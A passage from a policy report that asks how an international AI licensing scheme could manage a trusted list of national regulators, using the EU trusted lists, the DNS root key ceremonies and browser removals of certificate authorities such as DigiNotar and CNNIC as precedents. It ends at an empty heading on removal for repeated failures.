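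But a short deadline is easy to miss, and a late list can lock out honest users. On 9 August 2025 Ísland.is, the Icelandic government's website, showed the Belgian list as expired because its next update had been due on 27 July. The signature was still valid, but software that followed the standard would have had to reject the list, along with every Belgian company on it. *Processing of national Trusted Lists*, by the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that when software cannot process a country's list, a certificate from that country may still be valid, but somebody has to verify it another way. A bank can telephone Brussels about one contract, but an AI chip that had stopped working would need some equivalent fallback, which would become an attractive target for anyone trying to get round the list.

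### What the system can do about a state

Everything so far concerns a company that breaks the rules under a regulator that does its job. If the regulator is careless, or its government is protecting a national company, the EU system offers very little help, because the supervisory body that should act is the one causing the problem.

The Commission has no veto over the national lists. Under Article 22 of the regulation, each state tells the Commission where its list is and which certificates are used to sign it, and the Commission must publish that information. Nothing in the chapters on trust services and supervision lets the Commission alter an entry, reject a list or drop a country as punishment.

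The European Commission has the technical means to remove a country, since it signs the top list. If it left a country's pointer out of the next version, software across the EU would soon stop finding that country's companies. But those companies get their legal status from the national list, which would still exist, and other states would still have to recognise their services. Banks would then have software that rejected signatures they were legally required to accept. An AI licensing system would need to avoid this mismatch by giving whoever signs the top list the power to drop a regulator, or by making the signer carry out the decisions of a body that has that power.

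Other states cannot do much either. A supervisory body can ask its counterpart to investigate a company or take action against it, but the counterpart may refuse if the request is disproportionate, outside its powers or incompatible with the regulation. The two bodies can take the matter to a Cooperation Group of member states, chaired by the Commission, but the group can only discuss it. Browser makers may take precautions against particular certificates over a security breach, which is a much narrower step than rejecting all certificates from a country.

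The regulation is stricter about national identity schemes, which governments often run. Member states review each other's schemes before these can be used across borders. If hackers break into a scheme, the state responsible for it must suspend it, and must withdraw it if it cannot repair the damage within three months. But no other state can do either on its behalf. The rules for trust services include no similar review of supervisory bodies. They require states to give these bodies enough powers and resources, but leave out the word "independent", which appears in the matching rule for digital identity wallets.

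The EU can tolerate this gap partly because it has other remedies. The Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law, and the Court can impose fines if the state ignores its judgment. This is slow, but governments know it can happen. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have no such court. If it copied only the EU's lists, each government would decide whether its own regulator deserved to stay on the list.

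The EU's rules for services from non-EU countries offer a better model. These services count as qualified only if the EU recognises them, through an agreement with the country or a Commission decision that a committee of member states has considered. The country must meet equivalent requirements and publish its own list. This resembles the certification of countries that Trager and colleagues propose for AI. However, the EU's procedure has been hard to use. Delos called it "not that practical" as written, and reported that by September 2019 the EU had not recognised any country this way, although Ukraine, Georgia, Mexico and several others were candidates.

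### How the United Kingdom's list left the system

One country, the United Kingdom, has left the system. It stopped taking part when the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020, and its list closed at version 25. That final version is dated one second before midnight, Brussels time. Its next-update field is empty, which software interprets to mean that no newer version will come.

The Commission still points to the closed British list so that people can check what status a British company had before the exit. ETSI's *Scheme/community rules of the final EU UK TL* describes the two copies that the Commission keeps. The first is the original with its British signature, stored with the last top list from before the exit and the first from after it. A timestamp covers all three, as evidence that the British signing certificate was accepted at the time. The second copy carries the Commission's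 own signature so that ordinary software can still read it. If the two copies differ, the original takes precedence.

The Commission has to maintain the second copy, and signed it again on 28 April 2026, the day before the new format took effect. The United Kingdom runs its own list outside the EU system. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, has managed that list since October 2022, according to its *Using the UK Trusted List*.

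The United Kingdom's case shows that a country's list can close without casting doubt on the signatures its companies supported earlier. But the country left by agreement, on a date known in advance, and nobody had accused its supervisory body of wrongdoing. Its own list operator published the final version. A government fighting to keep its regulator on an AI list would be unlikely to do the same, so whoever managed the list would need the power to close the entry without that government's help.

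### A list entry for an AI regulator

The table shows an example entry for the regulator of an imaginary country, Ruritania. An international certifier has removed the regulator from the list for one class of licence after it let a laboratory skip an evaluation. The example is inferred from the EU format, and no AI proposal has adopted it.

| Field | Example | Does an EU list have it? |
|---|---|---|
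| Issuer | Ruritanian AI Safety Office, with address | Yes |
| Scope | Data centres in Ruritania; training runs up to 10^27 FLOP | Country only |
| Licence class A | Training, with its own public key | Yes, as a type of service |
| Status of class A | Withdrawn from 1 October 2031 | Yes |
| Licence class B | Deployment, with its own public key | Yes, as a type of service |
| Status of class B | Granted from 1 March 2029 | Yes |
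| History | Class A granted from 1 March 2029 to 30 September 2031 | Yes |
| Reason for the change | Licence signed without the required evaluation | No |
| Decision-maker | Board of the international certifier | No, since it is always the national supervisory body |
| Licences in doubt | Training licences signed from 15 June 2031 | No |
| Latest assessment of the issuer | May 2031, with a link to the report | No |

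The scope field needs more detail than in the EU, where the country and type of service are usually enough. A regulator may have the authority to license moderately large training runs but not the very largest. A laboratory in one country may also rent a data centre in another, so the list should show which country's regulator has to sign. In this example, it is the regulator in the country where the data centre is located. Listing the size limit would also help with the different thresholds that ControlAI, Belfield, and Trager and colleagues suggest, because a cloud provider could see at once whether a licence was within the regulator's authority.

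If Ruritania signs training and deployment licences with separate keys, the certifier can withdraw one class and keep the other. If it signed both with a single key, software could still tell them apart by reading each licence, but anyone who stole the key could issue both kinds, and the certifier would then have to withdraw both.

A qualified service on the EU list has one of two statuses, "granted" or "withdrawn", although EU states may temporarily suspend an individual certificate. An AI list would probably need a third status, "suspended". Investigating whether a regulator ignored a failed evaluation could take months, and during that time other countries might want to refuse its new licences without declaring it guilty.

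The field for licences in doubt fills a gap left by the EU's ban on backdating status changes. The status of Ruritania's regulator changes on 1 October, but the certifier believes the trouble began on 15 June. Backdating the change would make it look as if cloud providers had broken the rules in July, even though they had checked the list and found the regulator in good standing. The field instead records 15 June separately, so providers know to recheck licences issued between the two dates, and the status history stays accurate.

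Stating why an issuer was removed matters more for AI because what should happen next depends on the reason. If a thief has copied the regulator's key, its staff may be blameless and could return to work with a new one, but a new key would not solve the problem if they had knowingly signed a bad licence. Including the date and report of the latest assessment would help other governments judge how far to trust the listing, especially if the assessors had not visited for several years.

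The EU lists name the companies that issue certificates but not the certificates, because there are too many of them. Each company keeps its own database and must tell anyone who asks, free of charge, whether a certificate is still valid. Few laboratories can afford to train a frontier model, so an AI list could include every licence that each regulator had signed. A cloud provider could then refuse any licence that was missing from the list, even if its signature was valid. Someone who forged a licence with a regulator's stolen key would have to get it added to the list, where the regulator could see it.

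## Who should hold the root key?

The reliability of a trusted-issuer list depends on who controls the root key that signs it, because cloud providers and chips would accept anything with a valid signature from that key. Whoever controls it can therefore admit a false issuer, such as an office that exists only to license one company's secret training run, or remove a regulator that has done nothing wrong. They can also refuse to sign anything, in which case the existing certificates and lists would expire and eventually no licence would be accepted anywhere.

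### Certifying regulators or signing a list

Suppose the root key signs a five-year certificate for each national regulator. Its holders need to meet only when a regulator joins or renews. A refusal to sign does little damage at first, because existing certificates remain valid. But removing a regulator is awkward, because the holders have to publish a notice withdrawing its certificate and make sure everyone who relies on the certificate sees the notice. A false certificate is also hard to spot, because a corrupt holder could show it to one data centre and nobody else.

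If the root key signs only the list of regulators, removing a regulator is easier. The holders publish a new version with that regulator's status changed, and the old version soon expires. But they have to keep signing new versions. If the list expired every week, they would have to sign 52 times a year, and if they refused for two weeks, licensing could stop worldwide.

A compromise is to use the root key a few times a year to certify a second key, whose keeper signs the weekly lists. The root key can then stay locked away most of the time, and its holders can replace the second key if someone steals it. The internet's domain name system works much like this, but the European Commission signs its top list directly.

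### Dividing the key among nine holders

Few governments would trust a single official or a foreign government with the power to approve and remove licensing authorities. Threshold signing divides that power among n holders, at least k of whom must take part in each signature.

This is possible because people can split the arithmetic of signing between them. In the earlier RSA example, the regulator used the private key 7 to turn the hash 4 into the signature 16. Suppose two people hold that key in parts, one with the number 2 and the other with 5. The first computes 4² = 16. The second computes 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 12 after division by 22. Multiplying 16 by 12 gives 192, which leaves a remainder of 16 after the same division. They have produced the regulator's signature without putting the two parts of the key together.

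That version needs both holders. To let any two of three sign, the person dividing the key can encode it in a straight line. For example, if the private key is 7, the line could be y = 7 + 3x, whose height is 7 where x is 0. Each holder receives one point on the line, at x = 1, 2 or 3, where the heights are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can draw the line and find the 7, but one holder can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. If six holders must sign, the key is encoded in a curve that takes at least six points to determine. Real schemes use much larger numbers and can combine partial signatures without ever rebuilding the key.

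A cruder method gives each holder their own ordinary key, and the relying party's software counts the signatures. The files are longer, but everyone can see who signed, and different decisions can easily have different thresholds.

With n holders and a signing threshold of k, any k holders can misuse the key together, whatever signing method they use. Any n − k + 1 holders can block a signature by refusing to sign, because fewer than k remain. With nine holders and a threshold of six, six can misuse the key and four can block its use. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising the threshold makes misuse harder and obstruction easier.

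| Signatures needed, out of nine | Holders who can misuse the key | Holders who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

Requiring six of the nine key shares would suit a world with two rival camps. If the United States and three allies held four shares, China and three partners held four, and a neutral country held the last, neither camp could reach six even with the neutral country's help. Admitting an issuer would therefore take support from both camps, but either camp could block every admission. This assumes that the holders act independently, apart from any loyalty to their camp. If all nine answered to one government, that government would control the key.

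### Needing fewer signatures to suspend

It seems reasonable to make suspending a regulator easier than admitting one. A wrongful suspension delays some training runs, whereas a wrongful admission could let a laboratory train a dangerous model. There is also less time to collect signatures when a thief is issuing licences with a regulator's key.

Suppose any four of the nine holders can suspend an issuer, while admission still takes six. Blocking a suspension then takes six holders instead of four, so a country with three allies can no longer protect its regulator. In the example with two camps, though, either camp could suspend any regulator on the other side without outside support. If the threshold were five, a camp would also have to persuade the neutral country.

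The rule for lifting a suspension matters just as much. If lifting one takes six signatures, the four holders who imposed it can keep it in place indefinitely, which amounts to removal. One solution is for suspensions to lapse after, say, 90 days unless six holders confirm them. A lapsed suspension could not be reimposed on the same grounds.

Four holders already have a slower way to suspend a regulator. They can refuse to renew its certificate, or refuse to sign any list that includes it, which would eventually freeze everyone else's licences too. Letting four holders suspend a single regulator directly would do less harm to the others, but letting three do it would give them a new power.

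### The internet's root key

When someone visits a website, the domain name system (DNS) looks up the numerical address behind its name. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let computers detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain that leads up to one root key, which *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) describes as the system's single trust anchor. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, is responsible for the key, and its IANA arm looks after it.

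The DNS root key signs very little. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, its holders usually meet four times a year to sign a set of working keys for a three-month period. Verisign, an American company, uses the working keys to sign the root zone, which is the list of top-level domains such as .fr and .org. The holders have no say in which domains are on the list. The holders of an AI root key could have an equally narrow job, carrying out removals that another body had ordered.

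Copies of the key sit in tamper-resistant devices at two facilities, one on each coast of the United States, according to IANA's *Launch TCR Selection*. Each facility has seven cryptographic officers, volunteers from the internet's technical community. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of the seven are needed to activate a device. Each officer brings a physical key to open a safe deposit box at the facility, takes out a smart card and inserts it into the device. The PIN for every card, 11223344, is printed in the policy, so the protection comes from controlling who can reach the cards.

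Under the threshold, three officers could misuse the key at their facility and five could block its use. Misuse would be harder in practice, because the cards stay in the building and the officers would need help from staff. The quorum controls access to devices that each contain the whole key, so this is not threshold signing in the strict sense. Someone who managed to break open a device would not need any officers.

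Seven more people keep shares of the key that decrypts the backups. Five of them could rebuild that key after a disaster, but not if three shares were lost. Nobody affiliated with ICANN or Verisign may be an officer or hold a share. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 14 officers under 13 countries, including Chile, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe, and only one under the United States. A Chinese holder has kept one of the backup shares since 2010, and a Russian was an officer until 2023.

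A typical ceremony takes three to four hours, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, and IANA calls more than three officers in case someone's flight is late. The officers watch the procedure and tell the internet community whether staff carried it out properly. IANA (2026) reported that the key's management had passed its sixteenth consecutive audit without an exception. That is a good record, but an audit of procedures might not reveal a secret break-in.

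The location would be a problem for AI licences. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* asks officers to keep a valid US visa if they need one, and to be ready for an emergency ceremony at about 48 to 72 hours' notice. IANA lists all seven west-coast officers under countries other than the US. The US government could stop the west-coast facility from signing by turning five of them away at the border, or by closing the building. China would hardly accept this for a system that decided whether its laboratories could train models. True threshold signing would help, because each holder could sign at home.

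The DNS also has a partial answer to a freeze. Its signatures must normally expire within 180 days, so the system could not run much longer than that without a new ceremony. In April 2020, during the pandemic, IANA added a provision that lets it prepare signatures further ahead in a disaster and hold them until it needs them. ICANN notes that the pandemic forced officers to attend ceremonies remotely for a time. An AI scheme could do the same for the keys that sign its list, but not for the list itself, because a list signed in March for use in October would still include a regulator removed in June.

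### The key replacement of October 2026

IANA has replaced the DNS root key twice. The first replacement, in October 2018, came a year late. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* reports that engineers used the delay to contact software developers and network operators who had not yet adopted the new key.

The second replacement was also delayed. IANA generated a key in April 2023 but abandoned it because a hardware change required a new one. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, staff generated the current key in April 2024, published it on 11 January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026.

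Most resolvers, the computers that look up names, can adopt a new key automatically. The old key signs the new one, and a resolver starts to trust the new key after seeing it for 30 days. The wait gives the real operator time to notice if a thief has used the old key to introduce a key of their own. According to ICANN, more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key by July 2026.

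ICANN announced on 15 October that it had completed the switch to the new root key as planned and was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* also describes no known major disruption, but cites a report of undelivered email on servers running older versions of Ubuntu.

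*ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) describes a smaller failure, in which a year-old home router rejected genuine answers because the latest ASUS software trusted only the old root key. Reddit's main address still worked, but its images did not load. The new key had been public for 21 months, and an independent version of the router's software had included it since February. If a large manufacturer can miss a change announced that far ahead, the makers of AI chips could too.

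IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and delete it in April, when it will also generate the next one. For that replacement, IANA intends to change the type of signature as well as the key.

### Licences that several governments sign

Governments could also share control of individual licences. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might accept a licence from any one of a set of governments, or require signatures from all of them or a majority. If any one of nine governments can issue a licence, a laboratory can go to the most lenient one. If all nine have to sign, any of them can block a rival's laboratory for commercial reasons. Under a majority rule, it takes five governments to approve a licence or to block one.

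A majority rule could have stopped the laboratory that skipped its evaluation, because its own regulator's signature would not have been enough. But the extra signatures would add little if the other governments copied the home regulator's decision without checking the evidence. If they inspected the laboratory properly, they might learn the technical secrets that Trager and colleagues wanted national regulators to protect.

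Petrie and colleagues also propose that chips could require approval from several states for a large new training run. Some key states, or a large majority, might have to sign any change to the rules built into the chips. They accept that a worldwide system for controlling computing power could be badly abused, and consider approval by several major states the most important safeguard. General rules are somewhat less open to abuse because they normally apply to everyone, whereas a licensing authority can single out one company.

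They also suggest that a chip whose licence had expired could fall back to a restricted set of safe uses instead of switching off. This would make a freeze less harmful and so weaken the bargaining position of any group that threatened one. It would still stop frontier training, which is what the licences are for.

No quorum can permanently bind a country that makes its own chips, because that country can start producing chips without these controls. Petrie and colleagues argue that states might stay anyway. In their model, the agreement holds if a state that leaves has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, if uncoordinated development carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and if winning is no more than about 1.5 times better than the existing balance of power. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If staying is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth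 nothing, leaving is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is roughly the same as staying. The result is sensitive to these guesses, and a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent would find leaving more attractive.

The necessary hardware is also some way off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. It finds that those most needed to verify a treaty, including enforcement built into chips, are the least mature. Cloud providers' billing records can already be used for monitoring, and identity checks on their customers are near-term. An on-chip meter that counts operations still requires research and development, meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype.

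The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, then four more years to deploy them widely. Work that began in April 2026, when the paper appeared, would finish between late 2031 and 2034. By then chip manufacturing may be less concentrated, which would make the controls harder to impose. A jointly held root key need not wait for on-chip mechanisms, because cloud providers could check licences with ordinary software.

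### Losing or replacing the key

Nine holders with a threshold of six can lose three shares and still sign. If they lost a fourth, they couldn't sign anything, so they need to find out about losses early. IANA makes the people who hold its backup shares prove every year that they still have them.

If the whole key is lost, existing lists continue to work until they expire, but the holders cannot sign new ones. Theft is worse, because the thief's signatures are as valid as the holders'. The holders can still use a stolen key to sign its cancellation, but they cannot safely use it to name a replacement. The Commission's pivots have the same weakness.

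The best protection is a standby key that relying parties already trust. IANA now plans to replace its root key about every three years and to publish each new key about two years before it is due to start signing, so that the new key could take over early if needed. But IANA stores its keys at the same two facilities, so a burglar might get both the current key and the standby. An AI scheme could give the standby key to different holders in different countries.

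If IANA staff lose track of a device or card carrying a new key between facilities before the key enters service, they must treat the key as compromised and never use it. This rule is sensible when they would only have to generate another key. It would be much harder to follow once millions of chips relied on the key, and holders might be tempted to explain away a suspicious gap in the records.

AI chips also differ from routers in that their owners may not want a new key. The owner of the ASUS router wanted one because websites failed without it, but a laboratory might prefer its chips to keep accepting a stolen key if the thief was selling licences. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless they received a software update about every three months. If those updates also replaced the root key, a stolen one would be useful for only a few months.

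Some chip designs would prevent anyone from installing a new root key after manufacture. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one that scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with public keys in memory that the factory fixes permanently. The manufacturer would therefore have to include spare keys from the start. An attacker would have no single part to disable, and 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A single security processor in a sealed enclosure could accept new keys, but breaking that processor would defeat the whole system. Whoever signed its updates could also replace the root key on every chip, so the update key would need a threshold at least as high as the root key's.

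## How and why have browsers removed certificate authorities?

Browser makers have removed or restricted more than a dozen certificate authorities since 2011. Governments ran at least three of them, in France, India and China. The EU has no procedure for removing a country from its trusted lists, so these three cases are the closest precedent on the web for removing a national AI regulator. The comparison is inexact because an AI licence depends on a judgement about safety, whereas a website's certificate confirms who controls the site, which outsiders can usually check.

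### How root programmes choose whom to trust

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each have a root programme, the rules and staff for deciding which certificate authorities their software trusts. Each programme maintains a root store, a list of trusted root certificates that comes with the browser or operating system. Someone who installs Firefox therefore accepts Mozilla's choices, usually without knowing it.

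These choices matter because a trusted authority can issue certificates for any website, as Google (2023) explained. A company in Taiwan can issue one for a bank in Brazil, even if the two have never dealt with each other. Every new authority gives attackers another target, and a single insecure authority puts every website at risk. An AI regulator would normally license only the data centres in its own country, so a bad regulator could issue fewer improper licences. But a dangerous model trained in one country could still do harm in all the others.

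To join Mozilla's root store, an authority must publish how it checks applicants and be audited at least once a year. Mozilla decides on applications through a public process and charges no fee. Authorities must also follow the Baseline Requirements, rules agreed in an industry group called the CA/Browser Forum. An authority that breaks a rule has to publish an incident report and answer questions until the incident is resolved.

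Mozilla's policy lets it remove an authority at any time and for any reason. It also commits Mozilla to act if an authority's "ongoing or egregious practices" fall short of the requirements, and to announce publicly when it has removed one for breaking the policy. An authority that objects can appeal only within Mozilla, to a committee of Firefox's technical leaders whose decision is final.

Google also reserves the right to remove authorities at its sole discretion, but its test is whether an authority's value to Chrome users exceeds the risk of keeping it. Under its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), Google judges that value mainly by whether the authority is actively issuing certificates, whether working websites use them and whether Chrome relies on them.

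This test is harder for small authorities to pass. Since any authority can certify any website, a small one is roughly as dangerous as a large one but less useful. If a certifier judged AI regulators the same way, it would find the American regulator almost indispensable, because so many frontier laboratories would depend on its licences. It could drop the regulator of a country with one data centre with little disruption. The trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose have a similar weakness.

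Browsers remove many roots for routine reasons rather than misconduct. Both programmes retire website roots whose keys are more than 15 years old. *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* (Wilson, 2026) described the changes to Mozilla's store as ongoing maintenance, including some that the authorities themselves had requested. An AI certifier with doubts about a regulator could let the regulator's certificate expire, which might be easier than proving an accusation.

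### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch company founded by notaries in 1998, sold certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and the Dutch government's online services. After an intruder broke into its network in 2011, the security firm Fox-IT investigated. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is Fox-IT's final report.

The intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June and reached the part containing the certificate servers on 1 July. The intruder first tried to make a false certificate on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July. DigiNotar found out on 19 July, when staff repaired an automatic test that compared the certificates issued with the company's records, and the two did not match. The company revoked the false certificates it knew about and hired security specialists, but did not tell the browser makers. By the end of the month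 it believed it had contained the problem.

DigiNotar had missed at least one certificate, which was valid for Google's websites. The break-in became public after a Gmail user in Iran wrote on a Google forum on 28 August, 40 days after the company discovered the break-in, that Chrome was blocking the site. Chrome makes an extra check on certificates for Google's own websites and had rejected this one, which other browsers would have accepted.

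By then somebody had been using the certificate for weeks to impersonate Google, probably by sending people to fake versions of its sites, which could have exposed their passwords and emails. A browser that received the false certificate would typically send a request to DigiNotar's server to check that the certificate was still valid, and the server logged these requests. The log contained 298,140 different IP addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues treat this as only a very rough estimate of the number of victims, because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some old browsers never sent the request.

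### Why no DigiNotar certificate could be trusted afterwards

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. The intruder had taken control of all eight servers that managed certificates. Those servers generally stored their own logs, and the investigators found evidence of tampering. Suspicious log entries could therefore help investigators find false certificates, but a lack of such entries did not prove that none had been issued.

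The investigators also found 236 serial numbers that they could not match to any certificate. Up to 198 of these may belong to false certificates that they knew about from the logs but never recovered. At least 38 remain unexplained, including two on the server that issued government certificates.

Another safeguard that might have limited the damage was that DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate secure device, where a key could sign only after somebody activated it with a smart card. But some keys were always active, because the servers used them to sign routine lists automatically. For the other keys, DigiNotar had no record of when the cards had been in use, except for the key for certificates used in shop payments, whose card had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

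Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers, so honest customers lost theirs as well. Rejecting only the certificates dated after the intruder arrived might not have been enough, because the intruder may have been able to copy the serial number and dates of a genuine certificate and change little except the public key. A false certificate could then appear to date from 2010. On 1 September DigiNotar set its server to approve only certificates on a list of known good ones, but a copy with a genuine serial number could presumably have passed that check too.

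If an intruder broke into an AI regulator, as one did at DigiNotar, a list of every licence the regulator had signed would protect its honest licence holders, provided that an independent body kept the list out of the intruder's reach. DigiNotar had no such list, and its customers suffered as a result.

Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains why it removed DigiNotar from its store. Attackers were already using the false certificates, Mozilla had no confidence that DigiNotar had contained the problem, and the company had failed to report it. Mozilla contrasted this with a break-in earlier that year at Comodo, another certificate authority. Comodo had detected and contained the problem and reported it immediately, so Mozilla blocked the false certificates and kept Comodo in its store.

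The same person may have attacked both companies, since Fox-IT found a phrase on a DigiNotar server that was also found after the Comodo break-in. DigiNotar's silence was one difference between the cases, and the much worse damage there was another. Still, it is sensible to be lenient with authorities that report problems promptly, because an authority that expects to be removed either way has little reason to report anything. The same would be true of an AI regulator that discovered a mistake in its own licensing.

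### The Dutch government's dependence on DigiNotar

Dutch ministries, lawyers, notaries and court officers used DigiNotar's certificates. DigiNotar issued the government certificates under the Dutch state's own root key. When Mozilla prepared to block DigiNotar, the government's computer emergency team said that the company issued these certificates separately and that, in its assessment, the intruder had not compromised them. The government asked Mozilla to exempt them, and Mozilla agreed. According to The Register (2011), Google made the same exception, and Microsoft possibly did too.

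Launchpad's bug report *Remove the exemptions for the Staat der Nederlanden root* records that Mozilla's first patch exempted only one of the two Dutch state roots in Firefox. As a result, websites that did not depend on DigiNotar's own root stopped working. On 2 September, Fox-IT's preliminary investigation indicated that the intruder had breached the server for government certificates after all. The government withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla dropped the exemption after less than a week.

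On 3 September the Dutch government announced that it no longer trusted DigiNotar. It also took over the company's operations through a director acting for the state. It could not shut the company down immediately, because public services needed time to find other suppliers. The government also arranged for Microsoft to delay the update that would make its browser reject DigiNotar's certificates.

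The Dutch telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. But the government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, 25 days after the government had withdrawn its trust. The tax administration kept its DigiNotar certificates even longer, adding other security measures and accepting the remaining risk.

The Dutch government made a mistake about its own supplier and corrected it within days, and there is no sign that it meant to mislead anyone. But it had a strong interest in believing that the certificates were safe, and Mozilla had little evidence besides the government's word. A government that vouched for its own AI regulator would have the same conflict of interest. It would also find the regulator harder to replace, because a country can have several certificate suppliers but would probably have only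 one body that licensed frontier AI.

### Restrictions on French and Indian government issuers

The French and Indian cases both involved intermediate certificates. An intermediate certificate lets its holder issue certificates for any website, unless the authority builds in a restriction. An organisation can misuse one to read encrypted traffic by loading it into a firewall on its network. When an employee visits Gmail, the firewall produces a false Gmail certificate, which the employee's browser accepts. The firewall can then read everything before passing it on.

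ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, ran the French government's certificate authority. It issued an intermediate certificate to another part of the French state, which created a further one and loaded it into a firewall to block websites it considered unsafe. ANSSI revoked the certificate as soon as it found out. In December 2013 Mozilla blocked the certificate too, and limited ANSSI's roots to addresses ending in .fr and 12 codes for French overseas territories, such as .gp for Guadeloupe. Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* describes the episode.

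India's Controller of Certifying Authorities resembles an AI regulator more closely, because it licenses the country's certificate issuers. In July 2014 Google discovered false certificates for several of its domains. They came from the National Informatics Centre, a government agency that held intermediate certificates under the Controller. The Controller revoked the intermediate certificates and told Google that a compromise at the agency had produced four false certificates. Google already knew of others, so it concluded that the extent of the breach was unknown. It then changed Chrome to accept the Controller's certificates only for seven Indian domains and their subdomains, including those of the government and the central bank.

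As with DigiNotar, the issuer's own count was wrong. But Google could keep trusting the Controller in part. Indian government websites kept working in Chrome, while the browser would no longer accept a false certificate for Gmail.

These restrictions worked because the main victims of a false certificate are the people who visit the website. If the French government misused its authority over .fr addresses, most of the harm would fall on users of French sites. A similar limit on an AI regulator would achieve much less, because the regulator would already be limited to laboratories or data centres in its own country, and those are the ones it would be most tempted to favour. Limiting the size of the training runs it could license would be more useful, since a regulator under suspicion could still approve small models but not frontier ones.

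### Why Mozilla treated China's CNNIC more severely

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) is a non-profit organisation under the Cyberspace Administration of China, a government agency. In 2015 it gave an unrestricted intermediate certificate to Mideast Communication Systems (MCS), an Egyptian company that wanted to issue its own certificates. CNNIC described this as a test, and the certificate was valid for only 23 days. The contract allowed MCS to issue certificates only for domains it owned or controlled.

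MCS stored the key in a firewall that could intercept encrypted traffic. The company later said that CNNIC had given it no guidance on storing the key and that it had considered the firewall its most secure system. When someone on the company's network browsed the internet, the firewall automatically produced false certificates for other organisations' websites, including Google's. Google reported this to Mozilla.

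In its analysis, Mozilla calls an authority's failures "ongoing" if the authority has made more than one significant mistake or repeated the same one. Mozilla considers the danger to users when deciding how many mistakes to allow. A single failure can be enough if it is "egregious", meaning that it is blatant and could seriously affect users' safety. Examples include knowingly issuing certificates that appear intended for fraud, and keeping such poor records that nobody can count the false certificates after a break-in, as DigiNotar did.

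Mozilla judged CNNIC's conduct egregious, especially because CNNIC had broken its own published rules, which did not provide for giving intermediate certificates to outside companies. CNNIC had also failed to check whether MCS could protect the key. CNNIC replied that the contract was a sufficient safeguard for a test, and that it had planned to update its rules before its April audit. Mozilla pointed out that an audit could easily have missed such a short-lived certificate.

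Mozilla compared the case with three earlier ones. The table includes those and adds India's.

| Authority | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Trustwave, a company (2012) | It knowingly issued two intermediate certificates so that a customer could intercept traffic on the customer's own network | Mozilla blocked both certificates and gave all authorities two months to revoke any others like them |
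| TurkTrust, a company (2013) | It issued intermediate certificates by mistake, and somebody used one for interception | Mozilla blocked the certificates and put TurkTrust's application for a new root on hold for about five months, during an extra audit |
| ANSSI, French government (2013) | Another part of the state used its intermediate certificate for interception | Mozilla limited ANSSI to French territories' addresses |
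| Controller of Certifying Authorities, Indian government (2014) | A compromised agency under its authority issued false certificates | Google limited the Controller to seven domains |
| CNNIC, Chinese government (2015) | It deliberately gave an unrestricted intermediate certificate to an outside company, which used it for interception | Mozilla refused all certificates dated from 1 April 2015, until CNNIC reapplied successfully |

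Trustwave received a lighter penalty than CNNIC, even though it had issued its certificates for interception and CNNIC had not. The main difference is that CNNIC had been warned. After the Trustwave case, Mozilla wrote to all authorities that it might remove their roots if anyone used their intermediate certificates for interception. CNNIC answered that it had never issued such certificates to third parties. In 2013 it confirmed that Mozilla could remove all its roots from its products if it knowingly issued improper certificates, and in 2014 it said that it operated all its intermediates itself.

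The comparison with ANSSI is harder. In both cases someone further down the chain had broken the issuer's rules, and ANSSI's certificate had also come after Mozilla's warning. Mozilla distinguished the cases because ANSSI had issued its certificate within the same organisation, whereas CNNIC had given one to an outside company it had not vetted. That did make CNNIC's conduct riskier, but Mozilla could also have limited CNNIC to Chinese addresses, as it had limited ANSSI to French ones, and its analysis does not discuss that option.

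Mozilla wrote that it could apply the same response to any other authority in the same situation. Its list of egregious practices is weak evidence for this, because two of the examples almost exactly describe what CNNIC had just done. CNNIC's replies to the earlier letters are more persuasive, since they show that CNNIC knew the rule and the possible penalty beforehand. An AI certifier would be in a stronger position if it collected similar written commitments from every regulator before any dispute began.

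CNNIC's penalty was also milder than DigiNotar's. Its existing certificates stayed valid, and it could apply to return. This was possible because Mozilla knew what CNNIC had done wrong and could ask it for a complete list of its current certificates. Mozilla still had to trust CNNIC not to backdate new certificates, and it reserved the right to impose a harsher penalty if it found any that were backdated.

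### Removal for repeated failures

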